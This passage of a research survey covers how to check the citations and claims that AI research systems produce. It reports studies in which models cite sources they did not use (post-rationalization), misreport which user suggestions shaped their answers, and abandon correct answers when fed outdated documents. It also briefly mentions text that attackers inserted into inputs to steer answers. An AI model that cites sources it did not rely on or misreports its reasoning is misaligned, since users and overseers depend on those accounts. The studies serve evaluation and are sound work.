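The judge's accuracy is also unknown. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand to adjust it, but they don't name the judge model or report how often it agreed with people. If the judge wrongly rejected good citations as often as GPT-5 rejected good answers in the FACTS comparison, perfect citations would score 73%. The effect may be smaller here, because single sentences are probably easier to judge than whole answers. A judge that was too lenient would instead raise the scores.

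These problems make the absolute scores hard to interpret. They matter less for comparisons between models, since every model went through the same process, but they don't cancel out entirely. For example, the matching problem affects a model that puts one citation at the end of each paragraph but not one that cites a source after every sentence.

### More searching, fewer supported claims

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research two of the models could do. They set the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, at seven levels from 2 to 150. The share of citations that passed the fact check was:

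| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant, so the models were still finding suitable pages. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models became overloaded and mixed up facts from different sources.

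That is plausible, but the design of the fact check could produce a similar pattern. A report based on many searches is likely to contain more sentences that combine information from several pages, and the judge may reject these because it considers each page separately. The study does not separate the two explanations. It also does not give the number of citations behind each figure, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-5.4's sudden drop between 100 and 150 calls is real.

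A more recent study, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), offers some support for the overload explanation. It examined three open-source deep research systems, each of which divides the work among several language-model agents: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report, so a mistake at any stage can end up in the report.

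To find where mistakes arise, Hirsch and colleagues compare each agent's output with the material that this agent received. A judge, GPT-5 mini, goes through the following steps for a sentence:

1. It extracts every passage from the agent's input that supports the sentence. A program confirms that the passages appear there word for word. If together they do not fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination.
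2. It removes the passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. It looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the agent dropped them.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If these are not enough to support it, some of the necessary citations are missing.

This procedure handles claims that need several sources, because the judge considers all the relevant passages together. Unlike Onweller and colleagues' fact check, it also distinguishes an unsupported claim from a supported claim with a missing citation.

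To test the judge, the researchers had people classify 50 sentences from AI-Q in the same way. The judge chose the same label for 38 of them, or 76%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge's kappa was 0.62, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 37% of the sentences. Two human annotators working separately reached a kappa of 0.71, only a little higher, although 50 sentences are too few for a precise comparison.

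Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with errors in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled. In AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. Combining sources therefore seems to cause errors, even when the judge takes all the sources into account. However, the agents ran on different models, which could also explain the difference.

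Hirsch and colleagues traced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the orchestrator had material that supported the sentence, but either the material had no citation or the orchestrator did not carry it over.

Hirsch and colleagues then instructed the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and gave it passages copied from the sources instead of the researchers' notes. The share of claims that their cited sources supported rose by five percentage points, with no loss in the quality of the reports.

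## Whether a supported claim is true

A support check assumes that the source is right, so it would not flag an apixaban dose based on an outdated weight in the patient's record.

Real patient records can be outdated, incomplete or wrong. *Appropriateness of DOAC Prescribing Before and During Hospital Admission*, a study of apixaban and similar drugs at one hospital, notes that the weights in patients' charts may be out of date. In *Inappropriate non-vitamin K antagonist oral anticoagulants prescriptions*, 13.6% of apixaban patients had no known weight. The prescribed dose may also be wrong. *Prevalence of Potentially Inappropriate Apixaban Prescribing Within a Single‐Centre Tertiary Hospital* classes the dose as potentially inappropriate for 53 of 128 patients who started on 2.5 mg for atrial fibrillation. A verifier that took the dose in such a chart as confirmation would often confirm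 a mistake.

To check whether the claim is true, software needs evidence from other sources, such as a recent weight or a newer edition of the label, and a way to choose between conflicting sources.

### Outdated and retracted sources

Good sources go out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tracks 1,535 medical questions through successive Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence from many studies. The reviewers later changed their conclusion on 512 of the questions.

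Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how outdated sources affect a model that already knows the current answer. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed, gave models the old guidance, and counted how often a right answer became wrong. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document. Older open models abandoned correct answers in 30% to 37% of cases when the document only appeared in the input, and in 66% to 75% when they were instructed to follow it. The open models followed an up-to-date document at least 97% of the time, so they seem to follow whatever document they get.

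Adding dates helped little. In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the guidance was valid on one date and obsolete on the other. The models rarely changed their answers. When the input also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

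For the apixaban patient, this suggests that a date beside the weight may not be enough. A rule such as "ignore weights more than three months old" would probably work better. But somebody has to write that rule, and many documents have no record of when they stopped being valid.

A model given the current guideline may still give an outdated answer. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models revised clinical guidance. One small model, Qwen3-4B, recognised the revision in 91% of its responses but fully applied it in only 59%. For the strongest model, the gap between the two rates was 20 percentage points.

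Retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper after publication, is a clearer case. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models recognised only 12% to 18% of them as retracted. They often replied that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, and when they did recognise one, they usually got the reasons partly or completely wrong. A verifier should therefore look up a paper's status online instead of relying on a model's memory.

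### Searching for evidence

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early system for checking long answers against the web. A language model splits the answer into self-contained claims and drops those irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a series of Google queries, five by default, and reads the results of each before writing the next. It then labels the claim supported or unsupported.

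Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared SAFE with human annotators, who could search the whole internet, on 786 claims from biographies. SAFE agreed with the annotators on 84% of claims, while FActScore, which looks only at a Wikipedia page, agreed on 70%. But each answer took SAFE 29 minutes and cost $0.49. Zhao and colleagues' own system checks Wikipedia first, then runs a single Google search for whatever it couldn't confirm. It agreed with the annotators on 89% of claims and cost $0.07 per answer.

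The extra searches in SAFE often returned the same pages, and Zhao and colleagues think the short excerpts Google shows sometimes caused the model to make errors. Still, all of these systems are cheap compared with human verification, for which Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim in the Japanese test described earlier.

One weakness of SAFE is that it labels claims "unsupported" both when the evidence contradicts them and when the search finds nothing.

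### An agent that follows written procedures

Professional fact-checkers do more than search and compare. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) had a language model write ten short instruction files from the published guidelines of the fact-checking department at the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). Their agent, SkillCheck, chooses the relevant files at each step of a check.

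One of its test claims, from 2020, was that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. **Divide the claim.** The agent breaks a complex claim into questions that evidence can answer. This one needs only the urban share and the year.
2. **Write queries.** The files suggest queries for different types of claim. The agent searched for figures from the World Bank, the United Nations and Nigeria's statistics office.
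3. **Gather evidence.** It found an estimate of 53.52% for 2022, and a speech from October 2020 in which President Buhari gave the figure as 52%.
4. **Rank the sources.** The files sort sources into four tiers of reliability. The speech came from a head of state but cited no data.
5. **Weigh conflicts.** The agent has to check whether sources that agree are independent of each other, and to look for evidence against the claim. Here the two figures differ slightly, but so do the years.
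6. **Decide, search again or abstain.** The agent found no statistics for 2020 and concluded that there was not enough evidence.

This counted as an error because the expected verdict was "supported". The same agent without AFP's procedures had accepted 53.52% as close enough. The better verdict depends on how exact the reader needs the number to be.

The claim comes from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Schlichtkrull and colleagues released it in 2023. It has the three labels used in FEVER and a fourth for claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. For each claim, Chen and colleagues' agent searched a fixed collection that mixed useful documents with many irrelevant ones. They also tested the agent on 199 newer claims, for which it searched the open web but could use only pages published before each claim.

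| Model | AVeriTeC, without procedures | AVeriTeC, with procedures | Open web, without procedures | Open web, with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.4% | 74.2% | 39.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.9% | 69.1% | 56.4% | 62.9% |

All four gains on AVeriTeC are below about five points, and Usmanova and colleagues warn that differences this small on such datasets may come from labelling errors. But every model improved, and the gains on the open web were larger. Giving the two GPT models AFP's original guidelines raised their accuracy by only about one point or less, so converting the guidelines into step-by-step instructions seems to matter. Most of the benefit came from better searching. The cost per claim with GPT-4o rose from about 1 cent to 7 cents.

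Another claim was that Amy Coney Barrett made a remark about stupid questions at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing. Without the procedures, the agent accepted the claim because she had shown the senators a blank notepad. With them, it checked the quotation separately, found no primary source and answered "refuted", which matched the dataset. But it had treated a similar lack of evidence about Nigeria as a reason to abstain. A full transcript without the remark would refute the claim, but a search that fails to find the remark is weaker evidence.

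### When sources disagree

The simplest way to rank sources is by type. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a reliability score:

rank score = similarity to the query × reliability of the source type

Suppose a blog post about apixaban has a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5, and the FDA label has a similarity of 0.8 and a reliability of 1.0. Multiplying the two gives the blog post a score of 0.45 and the label 0.80, so the label ranks first.

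Language models already prefer some kinds of sources over others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or product. They measured how far each model's answer shifted when they attributed the tables to different sources. Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

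Repetition overturned this ranking. All 13 models favoured a social media user's table over the government's when the user's table appeared twice. They still favoured the government's when two users' names appeared above a single table, so repeated text influenced them more than the number of people who agreed. This is a serious problem on the web, where many pages copy one another, and it supports the independence check in AFP's procedures. Most of the models also seldom chose "Can't be answered", even when the tables named no sources and there was no way to tell which was right. These were fairly old models that answered without reasoning first, so newer ones may do better.

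There is little evidence that ranking sources makes verdicts more accurate. In *ConflictScore* (2026), a score rose from 85.03 to 85.19 when a model first assessed how trustworthy the documents were. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a fact-checker that looks for primary sources, such as official records, before news reports. Removing this step did not significantly change its accuracy. Perhaps these tests contain few cases where a reliable source contradicts an unreliable one.

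Ranking sources by type can also lead to the wrong source. If a hospital record lists a patient's weight as 58 kg but the patient reports weighing 66 kg that morning, a rule that ranks institutions above individuals would favor the outdated weight.

Eldifrawi and colleagues looked for claims where three models, using new search results, all disagreed with the dataset's label. They attributed 57 such cases among 500 AVeriTeC claims to outdated or incomplete evidence in the dataset. In a sample of 100 cases from three datasets, human annotators largely agreed that the new evidence was better.

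In one example, the dataset labels as true a claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" masks did not protect the public from the coronavirus. The models labeled it false after reading that officials later reversed their advice. The original label looks right, because a later reversal doesn't change what the Surgeon General had said before.

Accuracy on AVeriTeC rose from 78% to 88% after Eldifrawi and colleagues removed 57 of the 500 cases. Removing 57 wrong answers would by itself raise accuracy that much, so the increase doesn't show that the system had become better at judging claims.

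### When the search fails

Usmanova and colleagues' August 2026 comparison of nine systems shows that results depend heavily on the evidence. Besides AVeriTeC, it used SciFact (biomedical claims written by experts), ClimateFEVER (climate claims with Wikipedia passages) and ClimateCheck (social media posts about climate, with 394,269 scientific abstracts to search).

The main measure was macro-F1, which is useful when some labels are much more common than others. For each label, precision P is the share of the verifier's uses of the label that are right, and recall R is the share of claims with that label that it finds. Then

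F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all the labels. In the 500 AVeriTeC claims that Eldifrawi and colleagues used, 305 are false. A verifier that called every claim false would have 61% accuracy, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.19 because it would score zero on the other three labels.

Sanctuary, the best system on SciFact, scored 0.70 there but only 0.31 on ClimateCheck, slightly below random guessing at 0.33. On ClimateCheck, its search tool had to match slang and hashtags with formal scientific prose. However, the paper is inconsistent about the ClimateCheck score. Sanctuary's F1 scores for the three labels average 0.51, which would still be a large drop but well above chance.

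Poor evidence was sometimes worse than no evidence. On ClimateCheck, adding retrieved passages lowered the accuracy of the smaller Llama 3.1 model by 24 points and that of the larger one by 19, although the larger model's F1 scores by label don't show this decline. On AVeriTeC, retrieved passages raised accuracy by 22 points for the smaller model and 7 for the larger. Replacing retrieved passages with the annotators' evidence helped most on ClimateFEVER, where a claim often needs several passages.

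Usmanova and colleagues also ran a small test with Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than Llama 3.1. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, it was right 81% of the time with no evidence, 38% with retrieved passages and 87% with the annotators' evidence. Letting it search a second time when unsure raised the 38% to 48%.

These results probably exaggerate the problem. The retrieved passages came from a simple keyword search. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study searched by meaning and could revise their queries, and they reached 67% to 77% on AVeriTeC. Claude may also have remembered some of the claims, since fact-checkers had already published verdicts on them. When the passages were irrelevant, "not enough evidence" may have been a sensible reply that the test counted as wrong.

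### Predictions that no source contains

Better searching can't help if the answer isn't there to find. An argument for this limit goes as follows:

1. A verifier can confirm a claim from sources only if the sources state it or imply it.
2. For a forecast or a new discovery, existing sources neither state nor imply the answer.
3. Therefore a verifier cannot confirm a forecast or a new discovery from existing sources. It can test only the premises, meaning the facts from which the model reasoned.

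The first premise follows from what it means for a source to support a claim. The second is easier to dispute, because an answer can be new and still follow from what is already known. No document states that this patient should take 2.5 mg of apixaban, but the drug's label and an up-to-date patient record together imply it. Similarly, a new theorem follows from accepted axioms, and a computer can check the proof.

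If an AI predicts that a patient will have a stroke within five years, a verifier could confirm the patient's age, diagnosis and blood pressure, but all of these could be correct whether or not the stroke happens.

One reply is that checking a forecast's premises still provides evidence about its conclusion. Suppose a model has made 100 forecasts, and 60 came true. A verifier finds a false premise in 30 of the 40 wrong forecasts and in 6 of the 60 right ones. Of the 64 forecasts that pass, 54 came true, or 84%. If a similar new forecast passes the same check, we have good reason to think it more than 60% likely to come true, even though no source contains the answer.

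This reply is convincing when many past forecasts have known outcomes and the new one resembles them. It is weaker for discoveries, which are often interesting because they differ from earlier cases. A model could also state only the true premises that support its conclusion, and a verifier that checks only the stated premises would not detect the omission.

Until the evidence decides a claim, the verdict should be "undecided". Some systems don't allow this verdict. For example, Zhao and colleagues' checker counts any claim it can't confirm as an error, so it would mark a true discovery as false. In *Facts Fade Fast*, the most common change in a medical verdict was from "not enough information" to a definite answer, once researchers had done the studies. A laboratory test can supply the missing evidence for some predictions, but checking a forecast about a patient may have to wait for the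 outcome.

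## Whether the answer depended on its source

A citation can point to a reliable source that supports a true claim even if the source had no effect on the answer. In the apixaban example, we can test this by removing the label from the system's input and asking again. If the system still recommends 2.5 mg, its citation is accurate, because the label supports the dose, but unfaithful, because it presents the label as the basis of an answer the system would have given without it.

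A single rerun can mislead, since a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) allows for this by defining dependence as a difference between two probabilities:

dependence of claim c on document d = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

If the system recommends 2.5 mg in 95 of 100 runs with the label and in 90 of 100 without it, the rates differ by 0.05, and the label hardly mattered. If it recommends 2.5 mg in only 20 of the 100 runs without the label, the difference is 0.75.

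*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term post-rationalization for cases where a model answers from memory and then cites a source that agrees. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved passages.) In the paper's example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that contains this fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and picked a document that matched. The user sees the same text in both cases, so comparing the answer with the document cannot show which happened.

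### Removing a source or changing it

A model may have used a source even if removing that source barely changes the answer. Suppose the input contains a drug label and a hospital guideline with the same dosing rule. If we remove either one, the model can still find the rule in the other. We would have to remove both to see that the answer depended on them. A model can also remember the rule from training, which can hide the effect of a source in the same way.

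The alternative is to change the source, for example by editing the label so that the lower dose reads 3 mg instead of 2.5 mg. A model that follows the label will then recommend 3 mg, while one that answers from memory will still recommend 2.5 mg.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested six small open models this way. A program looked for a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims, depending on the model, kept the original number and therefore came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

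Removing a source and changing it can give opposite results. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, could produce 220 of its claims without any passages, so a removal test would find that these claims did not depend on the passages. Yet when Abbas and colleagues changed the passages, 191 of the 220 claims changed too. Finding out whether a model would follow a corrected source therefore requires changing the source, because removal only shows whether the model needed it. In the apixaban example, a model that gives the right dose without the label may still follow the label when it has one.

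Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory more often when the dates in the passage were changed by more. When Abbas and colleagues moved years by two to five, it did so 4.6% of the time. When they moved them by 120 to 200 years, the rate was 16.3%, presumably because the new dates looked wrong. In about a quarter of the records for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters (adjustable numerical settings), the output gave the number in the passage, mentioned the one from memory and disputed the source.

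In ordinary use, a support check can't detect when a model answered from memory, because the cited passage usually agrees with what the model remembers. Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models did no better than chance at telling claims from memory apart from claims based on the passages. But this result may reflect the weakness of those entailment models more than a limit of support checks. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so the cited passage contradicted each claim from memory, and a good verifier should have flagged those claims.

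### Whether dependence matters to the user

A pharmacist who reads the dosing rule on the label and confirms the patient's age and weight has good grounds to accept 2.5 mg. It makes no difference to the patient whether the model's answer came from the label or from its training. When someone checks a single answer against a reliable source, it is enough that the source supports the answer.

Many users don't or can't check citations. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) point out in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that citations matter most to people who lack the expertise to assess the documents. A hospital might check a sample of 50 answers, find that the label supports all of them, and conclude that the system gets its answers from the label. If the system actually answers from memory, that conclusion is wrong, and after the label is revised, the system might keep recommending the old dose while citing the new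 label.

Post-rationalization can also hide disagreement between sources. A model that generates an answer and then searches for a passage to support it will cite one that agrees and may leave out another that contradicts it. A user who opens only the cited passage will see the support but not the conflict.

What an answer depended on also affects how much it adds to what the user already believed. If a doctor suggests 2.5 mg and the system gives the same dose only because of that suggestion, its answer is no further evidence that the dose is right.

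### Planting words in an irrelevant passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model cites a passage merely because its words match the answer. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations, to answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They then took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked the question again. Adding the phrase without any facts around it doesn't justify citing the passage.

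The model often cited the altered passage anyway. Among answers that repeated the phrase, it cited the passage 57% of the time when it had originally judged the passage relevant but not cited it, 55% when it had originally cited the passage for something else, and 12% when the passage was a random document.

*The Deterministic Horizon* overstates the 57% figure by citing it as the share of citations in current systems that may be post-rationalized. The figure comes from one model and one kind of altered passage, and it measures how often planting a phrase in a passage led the model to cite it. That rate may differ from how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

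Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026). In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

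The citation moved like this for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two of the three Wikipedia-based datasets, 9.1% on the third, and 2.9% on a dataset of web pages.

These rates are far below 57%, partly because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the planted phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers. Even without planting, the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers. If the share is similar after planting, counting only those answers would raise 14% to at most about 23%, so most of the gap must have another cause. Command R+ wrote each answer without citations before producing a version with them, which may have made it more likely to choose citations by matching words afterward.

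#### What the control adds

Khan and Bhuyan added a control that the original test lacked. They ran the model on the same passages without the planted words and subtracted:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

In the main version of the test, the second term is zero because the control repeats the original answer, which didn't cite that passage for the claim. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model ran on a setting that gives the same output for the same input.

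The control matters more when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. The researchers chose passages the answer already cited, so when they counted any citation of the passage, the rate without planting was 100%. The rate after planting was 79% to 90%, which would look like very strong evidence of post-rationalization without the control. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

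#### Rewarding correct answers

Developers often train search agents by rewarding them when their final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan compared three agents trained in this way with the model that all three started from:

| Dataset | Starting model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
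| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents improved. The only statistically significant difference was on the web pages, where R-Search did worse than the starting model. This is to be expected, because the reward depends on the answer and a wrong citation doesn't lower it. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points but could have missed a smaller one. It also gave every agent the same five passages, so it doesn't show how the agents cite when they search for themselves.

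#### What a moved citation means

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for their results. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the irrelevant passage did contain words from the answer. The model may have cited it in a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

A moved citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model may have used the article to answer that Ledger played the Joker, then chosen its citation by matching words. In that case, the original citation was right and only the new one is unfaithful. The test shows that the model's way of choosing citations is unreliable, but it doesn't show how many of the original citations were wrong.

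Evidence from inside a model supports this. van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones controlled whether the model added a citation.

Swapping the values at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect and could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. By that point, the model had apparently detected that the same name appeared in the document. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a process running alongside the one that produces the answer may determine whether the model cites. They studied one small model with short, simple questions,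 so larger models may work differently.

### Asking the model what it relied on

Users rarely have time to rerun a model with and without each source, so it would be easier if the model could report what its answer depended on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested such reports in October 2026. They gave the model questions along with a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to end its reply with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none".

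To test whether the suggestion had affected the model's answer, the researchers asked each question four more times without it. They call a suggestion influential if the model gave the suggested answer after seeing it, but in at most one of the four reruns. A suggestion is non-influential if the model gave a different answer after seeing it, or if at least three reruns also produced the suggested answer. They left out the remaining cases, where exactly two reruns produced the suggested answer.

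They score the reports by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions the model names + share of non-influential suggestions it does not name)

A model that always names the suggestion, never names it or decides at random scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not | Balanced accuracy |
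|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of the models almost never reported that a suggestion had changed their answer, while GPT-5 mini usually cited the suggestion, whether or not it had affected the answer. Suggestions seldom changed these models' answers. A wrong suggestion influenced the answer to 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about common misconceptions.

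#### Training on counterfactual labels

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to report more accurately, using a method they call CREDIT. It takes a model's own replies and replaces only the last line of each with one that matches the reruns. If the reruns showed that a suggestion influenced the answer, the new line names the suggestion and states that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise, the line reads "none". The model then trains on the corrected replies. The labels come from the model's own behaviour, so no human has to write them.

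On a test of 105 trivia questions, the four models' balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The frontier models answered the larger set, so their scores are not directly comparable with these. On that set, three of the trained models scored 0.79–0.81, well above the best frontier model.

Even these scores are less impressive than they look, because a trivial rule that names the suggestion as the source whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89. The rule works because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion led them to it. But users can already see whether the answer matches the suggestion, so the rule adds no information.

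Cases where the model agrees with the user are harder. If a doctor suggests 2.5 mg and the system recommends 2.5 mg, the doctor would want to know whether the system would have recommended that dose without the suggestion. The trivial rule scores 0.50 in such cases. On the larger set, the three trained models scored 0.69 to 0.75, compared with 0.50 to 0.66 for the frontier models, but they still made many errors.

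The training also has to cover the right kinds of information. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting whether it had relied on the output of a tool such as web search, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and other AI systems' answers together raised that accuracy to 0.84. The same combined training raised balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on passages from an outside dataset that argue for a wrong answer. It made almost no difference for notes in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions.

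Zhou and colleagues warn that a user may take "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge. They recommend also rerunning the model without each piece of information when a mistake could do serious harm.

### Finding the sentences that mattered

An input may contain hundreds of sentences, and removing them one at a time takes one rerun per sentence. ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, needs fewer reruns because it removes many sentences at once:

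1. Split the input into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them, with each sentence having an even chance of staying.
3. Compute how probable the model's original answer is, given the sentences that remain.
4. Repeat with new random selections, for example 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which sentences were present.

The linear model has the form

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

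Here p is the probability of the original answer, v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is not, and the weight w₁ is that sentence's score. The equation uses a logarithm because a sum of weights can go below 0 or above 1, which a probability can't. If deleting the dosing rule lowers the probability of "2.5 mg" from 95% to 50%, the left side falls from 2.9 to 0, so the rule gets a weight of about 2.9.

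The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it means that a few reruns can be enough. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite needed 32 reruns to find which two of the input's 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the answer.

Deleting sentences at random also helps with duplicates. Suppose the label and a hospital guideline both contain the dosing rule. About a quarter of the random selections will leave out both copies, and the answer's probability will drop in those runs. The linear model therefore gives each copy about half of the effect, whereas removing one sentence at a time would give both a score near zero.

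But the scores don't show how sentences combine to affect the answer. The lower dose requires both the patient's age and weight, yet a linear model would again give each about half of the effect, just as it does for two copies of a rule when either copy is enough. Telling these cases apart would require looking at the individual reruns.

ContextCite can also explain errors that a support check only detects. Suppose a model reads "at least two of three conditions" as "any of three conditions" and recommends 2.5 mg for an 82-year-old who weighs 70 kg. A support check would find that the label does not support this dose, and ContextCite could point to the sentence that the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used ContextCite to find text that an attacker had inserted into the input to control the answer.

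The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its words, which the leading commercial models do not provide, according to Abbas and colleagues. They also tried ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B and found that its scores identified claims made from memory no better than chance. However, they had defined "from memory" by changing the passages, while ContextCite deletes them. A model can follow a passage it doesn't need, as the 191 claims described earlier show. The poor result may therefore reflect the difference between the two tests more than a fault in ContextCite.

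### Tracing an answer to training data

If a model recommends 2.5 mg without the label, it must have learned the rule, or enough to work it out, from its training data. Finding the documents responsible is called training-data attribution. "Tracing" an answer to its training data can mean three different things, depending on the tool: looking for exact matches, estimating causal influence or searching for similar text.

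OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data of the institute's OLMo models, which is possible because the institute publishes that data. But a matching phrase such as "2.5 mg twice daily" could come from a page about a different drug, and the search would miss a page that gives the apixaban rule in other words.

#### Estimating influence

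The most direct test of influence is to remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see whether its answer changes. This is far too expensive for a large model with billions of training documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. As Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, the estimate combines the gradients of the answer and the training document. For an answer x and a training document z, it is

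influence of z on x = ∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The loss ℓ is low when the model assigns a text high probability. The gradient ∇ℓ(z) shows how the loss on document z would change if we slightly adjusted each model parameter. If the adjustments that make z more likely also make x more likely, the influence is positive. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their final values. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to adjustments that would sharply raise that loss.

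The Hessian is the main reason the calculation takes so much computing power. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it would have 64 quintillion entries. The method also requires a gradient for every training document. In practice, researchers use approximations, which make the estimates less accurate.

A more basic problem is that the formula assumes training has settled on a single best set of parameters. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that this isn't true of language models. The formula's estimates can disagree with the results of actually retraining a model without the document, and they can vary with the size of the model and the order of the training data. Two training runs on the same data can also produce different models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one document.

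Berdoz and colleagues start from a model's answer and work backward to look for the training texts behind it. They briefly train one copy of the model on the answer and another to make the answer less likely, then select the training texts whose loss differs most between the two copies. They tested this on models small enough to retrain. Retraining without the selected texts raised the loss on the model's sentence more than retraining without the texts selected by three other methods, but they tried this on only four sentences.

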